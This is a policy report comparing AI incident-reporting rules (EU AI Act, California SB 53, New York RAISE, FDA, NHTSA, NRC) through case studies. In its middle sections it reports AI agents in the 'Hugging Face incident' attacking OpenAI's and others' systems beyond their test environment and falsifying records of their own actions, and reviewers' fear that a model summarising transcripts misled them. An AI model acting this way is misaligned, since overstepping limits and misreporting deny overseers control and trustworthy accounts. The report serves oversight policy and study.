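The omission also removed the part of the event most relevant to other conditions. Another driver caused the first impact, but Cruise's own system then moved the car again. Any car with the same software might do the same after a different collision, such as one with a cyclist or a child. An engineer who didn't know about that failure could not reassess it.

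In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. It also reviewed its previous crash reports and amended four to add details about how its driving system had behaved. An AI developer that finds one of its reports was misleading could likewise review its others, because the cause, such as a habit of describing only the first impact, may have affected them too.

Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a charge while the company meets certain conditions. The charge was providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. By then, Cruise had already suspended driverless operations nationwide, after California regulators said its cars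 were a danger to the public (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).

The case shows why a regulator needs access to the underlying evidence, since no statistical method could have revealed the dragging from reports that left it out. NHTSA can legally require companies to file reports and answer specific questions, whereas Redwood and METR had to rely on what OpenAI agreed to share. The case does not show that AI developers commonly lie about incidents.

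### How much outside review can establish

Voluntary review can still achieve a lot. Redwood got OpenAI to add missing facts to its post on graders, and METR and Redwood published findings about the July incident that OpenAI might not have chosen to emphasise. But the company decides what the reviewers may examine. OpenAI set the July review to cover June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records came from July 7 onwards, the start date Fortune gives. The agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and they continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

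The choice of records within that period also mattered. On their first two visits, the three reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is likely to miss agents that behaved in unexpected ways. After the reviewers raised this problem, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, and they revised their report significantly. To test how complete the records were, they tried to find the agent that had written each of 100 random messages. They concluded that their records covered well over 95% of the relevant messages.

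The reviewers could not read all of this material in six days, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They checked what they could by hand, so the specific examples they read themselves are more trustworthy than percentages based on the model's classifications.

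Reviewers also need companies to invite them back. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but did not otherwise pay it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the reviewers say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They also say they knew a report like theirs might discourage other companies from seeking outside review, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure.

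METR has proposed a wider investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it would examine whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse under different circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, preceded by a narrower one to establish basic facts. A company could reasonably publish its own account in the meantime, as long as it makes clear which claims nobody outside the company has checked. OpenAI (2026) kept its original July 21 disclosure online and added dated updates, so readers can see how its account changed.

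### Scoring the cases

The table shows how each case scores against the seven steps for justifying a claim of no significant effect, with an eighth row for other conditions. The scores are judgements. The grader scores rely on Redwood's description of OpenAI's evidence, and the Cruise scores apply to the two reports that left out the dragging. For the Hugging Face incident, the first five rows apply to the claim that OpenAI's customers were unaffected, and the last three apply to the incident as a whole.

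A low score means the developer did not show its claim to be true, though the claim may still be correct. Anthropic scores poorly on detection partly because it explained why its tests had failed. A company that had kept quiet about this would have looked better to its users while telling them less.

| Step | OpenAI's graders | Anthropic's degraded answers | Hugging Face incident | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
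| Name the harm | Met | Partly: worse answers, but not what they led to | Met | Not met: left out the dragging |
| Set a threshold in advance | Not met: Redwood mentions none | Not met | Not needed for a claim of no impact | Not met |
| Establish exposure and duration | Partly: gave the share but withheld the scale | Partly: shares for one fault out of three | Partly: detailed dates, but not which customer records it searched | Not met |
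| Show what the investigation could detect | Partly: good for large effects, weak for rare ones | Not met: routine tests missed the faults | Not met: no detection limit given with the claim | Not met |
| Compare with a baseline | Partly: repeated the training of only one model | Not met: no comparison published | Not needed if the records show no access | Not needed: the injury was direct |
| Identify which safeguards worked | Partly: a scan found the error after training | Met: explained which checks failed and why | Met: explained which controls failed | Not met |
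| State what remains unknown | Partly: added answers after Redwood's review | Partly: said it could not reproduce one fault on Sonnet 4 | Partly: left the conflict over falsified records open | Not met |
| Assess other conditions | Partly: tested larger amounts of training, but not later models | Not met | Partly: mostly milder conditions | Not met |

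## What AI incident reporting rules require on actual and potential effects

Few laws require AI developers to report incidents, and most of those apply only after someone has suffered serious harm. A federal order required Cruise to report its crash, but OpenAI and Anthropic largely chose what to publish about their own failures.

By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York as having AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026. The list omits China, perhaps because the Chinese rules were not counted as specific to AI. According to the same paper, neither California nor New York requires public disclosure, and nobody in the EU has to combine the reports that different authorities receive.

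### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system (usually its developer) must report any "serious incident" to the national authority that supervises such products. High-risk systems include tools that screen job applicants or rank emergency calls. A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
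- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Incidents involving infrastructure must be reported within two days, those involving a death within ten, and all others usually within 15. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition mainly covers harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses.

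Suppose a tool for ranking emergency calls marks a heart attack as a minor complaint. Article 73 requires the provider to report the death if the caller dies waiting for an ambulance, but requires no report if a dispatcher spots the mistake and sends an ambulance at once.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance requires only a reasonable likelihood that the provider's system caused the harm. The provider can send an incomplete report first, then has to investigate and carry out a risk assessment. That assessment could cover potential consequences, but Article 73 doesn't mention other conditions, and the duty arises only after a serious incident. This likelihood standard applies only to the cause, so it doesn't help if nobody has noticed the harm.

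The Commission has drafted a form for these reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its questions cover when the incident started, ended and was detected, which product was involved, what went wrong and the likely cause. The "end date" could mean the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, which could be weeks apart for a patient who has gone without a medicine.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until November 7, 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* expected the final guidance to apply from August 2, 2026, but an undated Commission document lists it as still in preparation, and no final version appears to have been published. Providers may therefore have to rely on the Act and the draft guidance to interpret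 their reporting duty. Failing to report can still bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Latham & Watkins.

### What the Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, partly because complying was more burdensome than expected. The regulation postpones most of the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift.

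Article 73 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed and do not yet apply as of December 2026. A court might find a way to give the duty effect earlier, but the more natural reading is that it has little or no practical force until December 2027.

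Some systems may remain outside Article 73 for much longer. When a provider puts a system on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act's high-risk duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in 2026 and never redesigned might therefore never come under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030.

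The Omnibus also postpones two duties that would have helped address potential harm. Article 20 requires a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to investigate and tell the authorities, even if nobody has been hurt. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system, such as an ambulance service, to tell the provider about serious incidents. Until Article 26 applies, a provider is less likely to hear about harm that it would have to report.

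The most important change for checking a claim of no effect is that the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, gets new powers, though these help only if the Office has some reason to use them. It can inspect the premises of the companies it supervises under the amended Act, copy their records, question staff and order access to their systems. Companies don't have to answer a simple request for information, but the Office can fine them for a misleading answer, and they must answer if it issues a formal decision. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* adds that where the Office is the only supervisor, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents directly to it.

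Article 73 covers medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights. Other incidents with these devices mostly fall under the Medical Device Regulation, which defines a serious incident as one that led, or "might have led or might lead", to death or a serious decline in health. The EU therefore already requires reports of potential harm from medical devices that contain AI, but not under its general rule for high-risk AI.

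### General-purpose models

The draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover the most capable general-purpose models, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of those models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how companies can report incidents under the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to report the harm, the victims or affected group, the chain of events and the model's role. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

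The Code addresses potential harm in one place, where it says that a signatory should report any patterns it has noticed that seem connected to a serious incident, and gives data on near misses as an example. Ten near misses before an accident are strong evidence of how likely another accident is. But the Code would not require a report of those near misses if the accident had not happened.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the Commission has published a separate template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement should make companies slightly less afraid to report, though it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in a report against them.

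*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the incident. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and the incident seems to fit that category although nobody was injured.

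### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

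The law recognises four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

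The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The developer must report the date of the event, a brief description, the reasons it qualifies for reporting, and whether it involved internal use of the model. No explanation is required if the developer decides that an event doesn't qualify.

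SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could break the law by publicly dismissing a risk it knew was real. But the ban doesn't require developers to give evidence for a claim of no effect, and it doesn't cover ordinary harms such as bad medical advice. Large developers must regularly send summaries to the state of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover potential harm, but developers don't have to reassess any particular incident in them.

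New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It now uses California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was broader in one respect, because it would have covered events such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York dropped that wording when it adopted California's definition.

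Arnold and Llerena (2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*) checked the Hugging Face attack against the shared definition, which Illinois's SB 315 also uses. The three categories based on harm did not apply. For the fourth, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had only used every available means to complete the task. The test was arguably not designed to elicit this behaviour, because it was meant to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. A materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest requirement to show, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the attack.

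They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood reported that agents had falsified some records of their own actions, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive. This finding could affect whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report, yet it became public through a voluntary review, more than a month after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. The law would work better if companies had to report before such facts were known, so that the report could help officials find them.

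### Voluntary templates

Incident reports would contain much more detail under three proposals than under the state laws. In 2025, the OECD published a voluntary reporting framework with 29 criteria, and Dixon and Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposed components for a mandatory system. Sidhu and colleagues published a template in July 2026, after comparing the OECD and CSET proposals with the Commission's.

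All the frameworks compared are meant to measure severity. CSET's framework covers the most, adding how often the harm occurs, whether it can be remedied, and whether the people affected had a choice about using the system. An older CSET framework, which the AI Incident Database uses, also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may occur.

The OECD framework is strongest on the context of use. It covers how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, whether the system caused the harm directly or only contributed to it, and whether people relied on it too much or deliberately misused it. Someone reassessing the failure under other conditions would need these details. CSET asks for more technical documents, such as the system cards in which developers describe a model's tests and limits.

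A reporter who ticks "children" in the OECD's list of affected groups doesn't have to say how many children used the system or whether anyone checked them separately.

In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, a reporter describes how the system was set up, how people used it, and any safeguards relevant to the incident. The template has no field for what could have happened under other conditions. The reporter must also choose at least one type of harm from a list without "none" or "near miss", so a near miss would have to go under "other". The number of people affected is optional, because a reporter may not know it at first.

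AI incidents are hard to compare when databases record different information. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared two public databases and found only six fields in common. Severity was hard to judge from either, and only one recorded who was harmed or nearly harmed. A regulator that wanted to compare effects on children across incidents would need to require that information from the start.

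None of these frameworks appears to require the reporter to explain how anyone searched for harm, or how small an effect the search could have found. An estimate of zero could therefore be based on a review of 30,000 cases or on a guess.

### Medical devices and automated vehicles

Two United States rules apply to AI products in particular industries. The FDA's medical device reporting rule, 21 CFR Part 803, covers AI software that legally counts as a medical device, such as a program that checks brain scans for bleeding. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

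Suppose the program crashes and fails to flag an urgent scan, but a radiologist happens to open the scan anyway and the patient recovers. The manufacturer must still assess what would probably happen if the program crashed this way again. Similarly, 10 CFR 50.73 covers failures that *could have* prevented a safety function.

Under the rule, a manufacturer doesn't have to report a malfunction if someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a doctor or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that it would not be likely to cause serious harm. But the manufacturer must keep the information behind that decision, including records of its deliberations, in a file that FDA inspectors can read. This is the only binding rule discussed here that requires a documented basis for concluding that a failure was not serious enough to report.

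In its guidance, the FDA also presumes that a malfunction that has already killed or seriously injured someone is likely to do so again. The presumption lasts until two years pass without another such case, or until the manufacturer has valid data showing that the chance of one is remote, so a few weeks without complaints would not be enough to overcome it.

Part 803 fits AI imperfectly. It defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the manufacturer specifies that its program detects 95% of bleeds, then missing one in 20 is arguably normal performance. The manufacturer would still have to report a death that a missed bleed may have contributed to, but perhaps not a miss that a radiologist caught. The rule also sets no numerical threshold for "likely", and it doesn't require the manufacturer to consider specific alternative settings,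 such as a hospital with no radiologist at night.

The other rule is NHTSA's Standing General Order on crashes involving automated driving, the order under which Cruise had to report. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report a crash on a public road if automated driving was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash met at least one other condition, such as a death, an injury that needed hospital transport, an airbag going off, or the car hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated systems, companies report many less serious crashes monthly.

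If a driverless car knocks over a cyclist, the company must report it even if the cyclist is unhurt, because the duty to report depends on what the car hit. An allegation of damage or injury can also be enough to make an event a crash under the order, so the company has less room to decide for itself whether the event counts as one.

If a self-driving car misses a cyclist because the cyclist swerved, the company doesn't have to report it, since there was no crash. The crash report form covers injuries, speed, weather, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, but not what would have happened at a higher speed.

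### The rules compared

| Rule or template | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Actual harm | Potential harm | Basis for a claim of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Serious harm that has occurred | Required; the draft form focuses on users | Risk assessment, only after a serious incident | Not required |
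| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Article in force; Code voluntary | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Harm and affected group | Near-miss data, if connected to a serious incident | Not required |
| California SB 53 | In force | Three kinds of harm, or deception that shows higher catastrophic risk | Short description | Not in the incident report | Not required, but misleading claims about catastrophic risk are illegal |
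| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Short description | Not in the incident report | Not required |
| OECD framework | Voluntary | An incident, defined by harm that has occurred | Type, severity and affected groups | Outside its definition of an incident | Not requested |
| CSET components | Proposal | Any incident or near miss | Severity, frequency and whether anyone can put it right | Covers near misses | Not requested |
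| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | Proposal | None set | Types of harm and people affected | No field | Only "known, estimated or unknown" |
| FDA, 21 CFR Part 803 | In force for medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | Required | Required for malfunctions | Required, but kept on file |
| NHTSA crash order | June 2025 version | A crash of a listed kind, even without injury | Injuries and damage | Not required | Not required |

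### How a finding of no harm can end the duty to report

If a reporting duty starts only when serious harm occurs, the developer's own investigation can determine whether a fault is reported. Suppose that Article 73 covered the discharge-summary tool, and that the fault put 20 of the 200,000 patients in hospital. The developer reviews some of the summaries, finds none of those 20 patients and concludes that there was no serious harm. As far as it knows, it has no serious incident to report, so no deadline starts. No authority receives the conclusion, so nobody outside the company checks how many summaries the developer reviewed.

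This becomes more likely the less thoroughly the developer looks. In the original sample of 3,000 summaries, reviewers who catch 60% of cases would have about a 16% chance of finding one that the developer has to report, but in a sample of 300 they would have only about a 2% chance. If the developer checks none, it has to rely on someone complaining.

A longer review also costs more and is more likely to lead to a regulator's investigation, so even an honest manager has a reason to choose a shorter one. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that companies have a reason to do risk assessments badly or skip them if the assessments can trigger a reporting duty but the law sets no minimum standard for them.

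The EU requires some monitoring, but *A pragmatic classification framework* points out that neither the Act's monitoring article nor the Code specifies how companies should analyse the data. When the evidence is too weak for an estimate, the paper recommends saying so openly. The reporting laws give developers little opportunity to do this. A developer that doesn't know whether anyone was seriously harmed will usually file nothing, just like one with strong evidence that nobody was.

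Other people can sometimes correct the developer. Hospitals may notice the harm themselves, and California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. This works best for sudden, visible harm. A missing tablet is hard to catch this way because the patient, the family doctor and the hospital may each see only one odd case.

### The case for narrow triggers

There are good reasons not to require a report for every failure. Wei and Heim cite ratios from other industries of up to 300 near misses per harm event. At that ratio, an authority that receives 50 reports of serious harm a year could receive 15,000 reports of near misses, which would take about 17 full-time staff to read at two hours each. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that wider reporting duties may burden both companies and authorities, especially if people must review the reports by hand. Officials might then take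 longer to notice the few reports that need urgent action.

Companies also need to know what the law requires of them, particularly when the fines are large. A death is usually easy to recognise, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's bad answer "could have" hurt someone, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might produce thousands of such answers a day. Sidhu and colleagues treat the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an open problem, so a law that just required companies to report all near misses would leave each company to decide what counts as one.

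AI Act reporting can also overlap with existing duties. EU financial firms, for example, already have to report major computer incidents under another law. According to A&O Shearman, the draft guidance would require these firms to file an additional AI Act report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. Without such limits, staff could spend the first days after a failure writing reports instead of fixing it.

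### The case for including near misses

If a law covers only disasters, officials will mostly receive reports about events they have already seen in the news. Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on what would most change the public's or government's understanding of risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed security control. Supporters of wider reporting also argue that some harms look trivial individually but are serious in total.

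A narrow reporting trigger isn't necessarily a clear one, so the argument from clarity is weaker than it looks. SB 53 is very narrow, yet Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether it covered one of the most closely studied AI incidents so far. NHTSA's rule about hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is wider, because it doesn't require an injury, but it is much easier to apply. Lawmakers could write similar triggers for AI, such as an agent escaping its test environment or a required filter being off for more than an hour. A company can usually establish facts like these within a day, without first deciding whether anyone was harmed.

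The burden is a stronger objection, but its size depends heavily on what each report must contain. Arnold and Llerena suggest short initial notices, periodic reports for non-urgent events, and letting companies combine and anonymise cases. The FDA already lets manufacturers of some devices report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries. If a developer grouped 15,000 near misses by cause, an authority might have only a few dozen summaries to read, although it would have to trust the grouping or check a sample.

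A wider reporting trigger also wouldn't be enough without a rule requiring evidence, because a developer could report every near miss and still write "no significant effect" under each one. The FDA's requirement to keep the basis for a decision on file seems easier to adopt than a wider trigger. It gives officials no extra reports to read and adds little work for a company that has already investigated properly, but nobody may ever check the file.

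## Which nuclear reporting requirements can be applied to AI

The FDA already makes manufacturers keep their evidence when they conclude that a malfunction was not serious. The NRC expects licensees to assess other credible conditions as well, and its own staff analyse the more serious events. Some of these requirements would work for AI almost unchanged, but others rely on things that nuclear plants have and AI developers lack.

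### How AI systems differ from nuclear plants

A nuclear plant runs in a few defined operating modes, so an engineer can work out what a failure would have done in each one. Its licence limits how it may run, and its designers have analysed the accidents it must withstand. A general-purpose AI model has no list of modes, because customers can use it for almost anything. No licence limits how often it may give dangerous advice. The developer may also replace it within months, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

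AI systems can also fail together on a much larger scale. Suppose 50 hospitals use 50 different discharge tools, and each tool has a 2% chance of a serious fault in any year. On average, one hospital a year has a fault, and ten having one in the same year would be extraordinarily unlikely. If all 50 use identical copies of one tool, the average is still one hospital a year, but there is a 2% chance that all 50 have the fault at once. However, one correction can fix all the identical copies.

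*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It lists the main objections to the comparison, which are that AI has many uses, is digital and hard to detect, changes quickly, and is largely developed by private organisations, and that people disagree about its risks. Some of these objections matter more for arms control than for incident reports. For example, an inspector might never find a hidden AI model, but a developer reporting on its own product has the logs. The variety of uses and the speed of change are still problems for incident reports, mainly when a developer has to assess conditions outside normal operation.

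*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) avoids part of this dispute by comparing AI with civilian reactors instead of weapons. It acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of a catastrophe can seem less clear for AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) adds that the NRC has improved its rules after accidents, whereas people who fear losing control of AI often expect the first catastrophe to be final. If they are right, developers have to learn from failures that did little harm, which makes the assessment of potential consequences more important for AI than for reactors.

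AI developers could start reporting incidents before they have risk models, by relying on engineering judgment as the nuclear industry did. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a group that studies the AI industry, trace nuclear risk models to a 1975 study that estimated the chances of core damage, a release of radiation, and illness or death. Its data were uncertain and it overlooked several causes of accidents, such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, so the NRC moved away from it in 1979. Plants were already reporting events by then, and the 1983 rule relied on engineering judgment instead of calculated probabilities.

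Guerra and Khlaaf's report is mainly about the AI industry's demand for electricity, which they argue is adding to pressure to weaken nuclear safety rules. If they are right, a future cut to a nuclear reporting rule might be weak evidence of whether the rule was useful. The NRC's earlier cuts are better evidence because the agency publicly explained each one.

### What the NRC cut between 1998 and 2000

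By 1998, plants had been reporting under the 1983 rule for 14 years, and NRC staff thought some of the reports weren't worth the effort. Callan (1998), in *Rulemaking to Modify Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*, gave late equipment tests as an example. A plant that missed a test date had to report it even if the equipment then passed the late test.

The duty to report any condition outside a plant's "design basis" also caused problems, because a plant's documents could contain several levels of design figures. In one case, panels were supposed to open at about 45 pounds per square foot so that the pressure in a building would never exceed 80. An investigation found that the panels would not open at 45, but that the building would still have stayed within its limit of 80. NRC staff disagreed among themselves about whether the plant had to report this.

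The final rule in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) stopped requiring plants to report a late test if the equipment turned out to work. Plants had to report a condition outside the design basis only if it was serious enough to meet another reporting criterion.

The NRC had also proposed a new criterion. A plant would have had to report any significantly degraded component if the same problem could reasonably be expected in similar components. Most of the commenters, nearly all of them plant operators, strongly objected for four reasons:

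- Other criteria already covered the significant events.
- People would disagree about what "significantly degraded" meant.
- Plants would have to screen every failure of a single component.
- The NRC would receive many more reports of little significance, which was the opposite of what it wanted.

These companies would have borne the cost, so they had an interest in objecting. But their complaint about the wording was reasonable, and the NRC replaced the criterion with a narrower one. Plants now have to report a single cause that could have disabled safety equipment in two or more different systems. An engineer can check this more easily than they can judge whether a component is "significantly" degraded.

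The NRC estimated that its event reporting rules took about 700 hours per reactor per year, roughly a third of one full-time job. The revision would require 200 hours of one-time work and then save 132 hours a year, so the savings would offset the initial work in about a year and a half. Travers (2000), in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*, expected no meaningful savings for the NRC. These are the agency's own estimates, and one commenter doubted that the work would decrease at all. They also don't show how much work similar rules would create for an AI developer, whose product may fail far more often than a reactor.

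Commenters raised two other objections that could apply to AI. Some argued that the public would be frightened by reports of safety systems starting when nothing was wrong. The NRC replied that plants had reported such events since 1983, that it knew of no undue alarm as a result, and that the commenters had given no examples. Another commenter warned that staff might disable safety systems during maintenance to avoid reporting an accidental start. The NRC kept the requirement but let plants report most of these events by telephone. An AI developer might switch off a monitor if every alert required a long form, so reports of minor alerts should be very short.

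The NRC knew which reports to drop because it had been receiving them for years. AI regulators have no such record, so if they begin with a narrow rule, they will have to guess which failures matter. Beginning with a broader rule that requires only very short reports, and then dropping the categories that prove useless, would be safer.

### The requirements one at a time

| Nuclear requirement | What it presupposes | Does AI have it? | What could replace it |
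|---|---|---|---|
| State the basis for a conclusion | Good records and an idea of what counts as significant | Records, usually, but no agreed thresholds | A threshold and a detection limit in every report |
| Describe the remaining safeguards | A list of safety systems and regular tests of each | Safeguards, but often no full list or test dates | A register of safeguards with the date of each one's last test |
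| Assess alternative conditions | Defined operating modes and analysed accidents | No | The settings in which customers use the system or the developer offers it |
| List previous similar events | A consistent series of reports about one plant | No | A log of failures across all versions and products |
| Send supplements | A plant that engineers can still examine | Only if the developer keeps the old version | A duty to keep the version until the final report |
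| Allow independent assessment | A regulator with experts, legal access and a risk model | Mostly no | Outside investigators with legal access |

The requirement to state the basis for a claim of no significant effect is the easiest to adopt, because nothing about it is specific to nuclear power. The NRC's exemption for late tests is a good model. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that forgets a weekly test of a safety filter could skip the report once the filter has passed a late test. A lack of complaints that week would not be enough to justify skipping it.

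A written basis is of little use unless somebody has done the reasoning. Some AI and nuclear companies want language models to draft licensing documents for reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf object that one purpose of licensing is for engineers to work out why a plant is safe, and that generating the documents doesn't achieve this. An AI developer that has a model draft its incident report might similarly publish a plausible explanation that nobody at the company has checked.

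In 2000, the NRC considered requiring licensees to report a much longer list of remaining safeguards, which would have covered equipment that staff could have used if the systems they relied on had also failed. Commenters objected that there was "an infinite combination of failures" to consider. The NRC limited the extra requirement to events during shutdown, when readers can't assume that the usual equipment is available, and replaced the hypothetical failures with a fixed list of safety functions. AI training and internal testing are similar to shutdown, because developers may run models without the safeguards that protect customers, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. A complete list of remaining safeguards is most useful in reports on events during these periods.

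The requirement to assess alternative conditions is the hardest to transfer, but the NRC limited this work too. Commenters wanted plants to report only conditions that *were* preventing a safety function. The NRC kept the words "could have prevented", but confirmed that licensees don't have to assume another random failure when deciding whether an event is reportable. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to report that its only bioweapons filter had been off for a day, even if no user asked about bioweapons. If a second filter was working, the developer wouldn't have to assume that it had failed too when deciding whether to report. It could consider that failure in the report itself if the two filters share a weakness.

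A list of previous events depends on consistent records. Public databases use different definitions, as *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes, so a developer's own log would be a better source. The log should cover every product that uses the model, because a single flaw in the model could affect, for example, both a hospital tool and a pharmacy tool. The NRC's single-cause criterion applies to similar cases in nuclear plants. In one of the NRC's examples, a plant finds a crack three quarters of the way through a valve stem and traces it to an unsuitable material, which workers had also installed years earlier in a valve in a different system. The plant may have to report the problem even though neither valve has failed.

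AI reporting rules should not adopt one exception to the single-cause criterion. Nuclear plants don't have to report equipment that fails together because of a shared dependency in the approved design, such as two pumps on one power supply. The NRC has already reviewed that design, but usually nobody has reviewed what would happen if thousands of products that depend on one AI model all failed at once.

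Requiring AI developers to supplement their incident reports would be simple. In 2000, the NRC extended the deadline for licensee event reports (LERs) from 30 days to 60, partly so that fewer reports would need correcting later. A nuclear plant can still be examined after 60 days, but an AI developer may have deleted the faulty version or changed the software around it by then, in which case a supplement would be based mostly on old logs.

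Independent assessment needs people with both expertise and access. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, may be a better model for AI than the NRC. According to Wei and Heim, it has no regulatory authority and lets outside experts and companies take part in its investigations. Companies have a reason to join because they gain access to information about the accident. An investigator that doesn't regulate also has no earlier regulatory decisions to defend, unlike the NRC after Three Mile Island. *Beyond Training* (2026) also recommends independent investigators for AI and warns of the risks when one organisation plays several roles. An AI investigator would still need a legal right to access logs and models, or it would depend on invitations, as METR and Redwood did.

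### Ortega's substitute for a licensed limit

Engineers can use a nuclear plant's licence to identify when something has gone wrong, even if nobody is hurt. The assurance cases that Ortega proposes would serve a similar purpose for AI. Each "national security case" would be an argument that a system does not pose an unacceptable threat, and any event that weakens one of its claims would be an incident.

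For example, a developer might claim that its system can't meaningfully help someone with technical skills but no cybersecurity training to intercept communications at a power facility. If the developer finds that the system is coaching someone through such an attack on an electricity substation, the developer must report it, even if the attack doesn't interrupt the power supply.

Ortega argues that this is easier to apply than the OECD's definition of a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Suppose staff learn that someone will use their system to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If nobody on duty knows about water systems, the staff may be unable to judge whether the attack could plausibly cause serious harm. It should be easier to check whether the attack contradicts something the company has already written.

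After a report, a government agency could examine the system and require changes at every relevant developer, not just the one that reported. This would help if several companies use the same kind of safeguard.

Ortega acknowledges some weaknesses. The proposal rewards developers for making few claims, because fewer events then count as incidents. The agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "this system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". But staff may find it as hard to tell whether an event weakens such a claim as to apply the OECD's definition.

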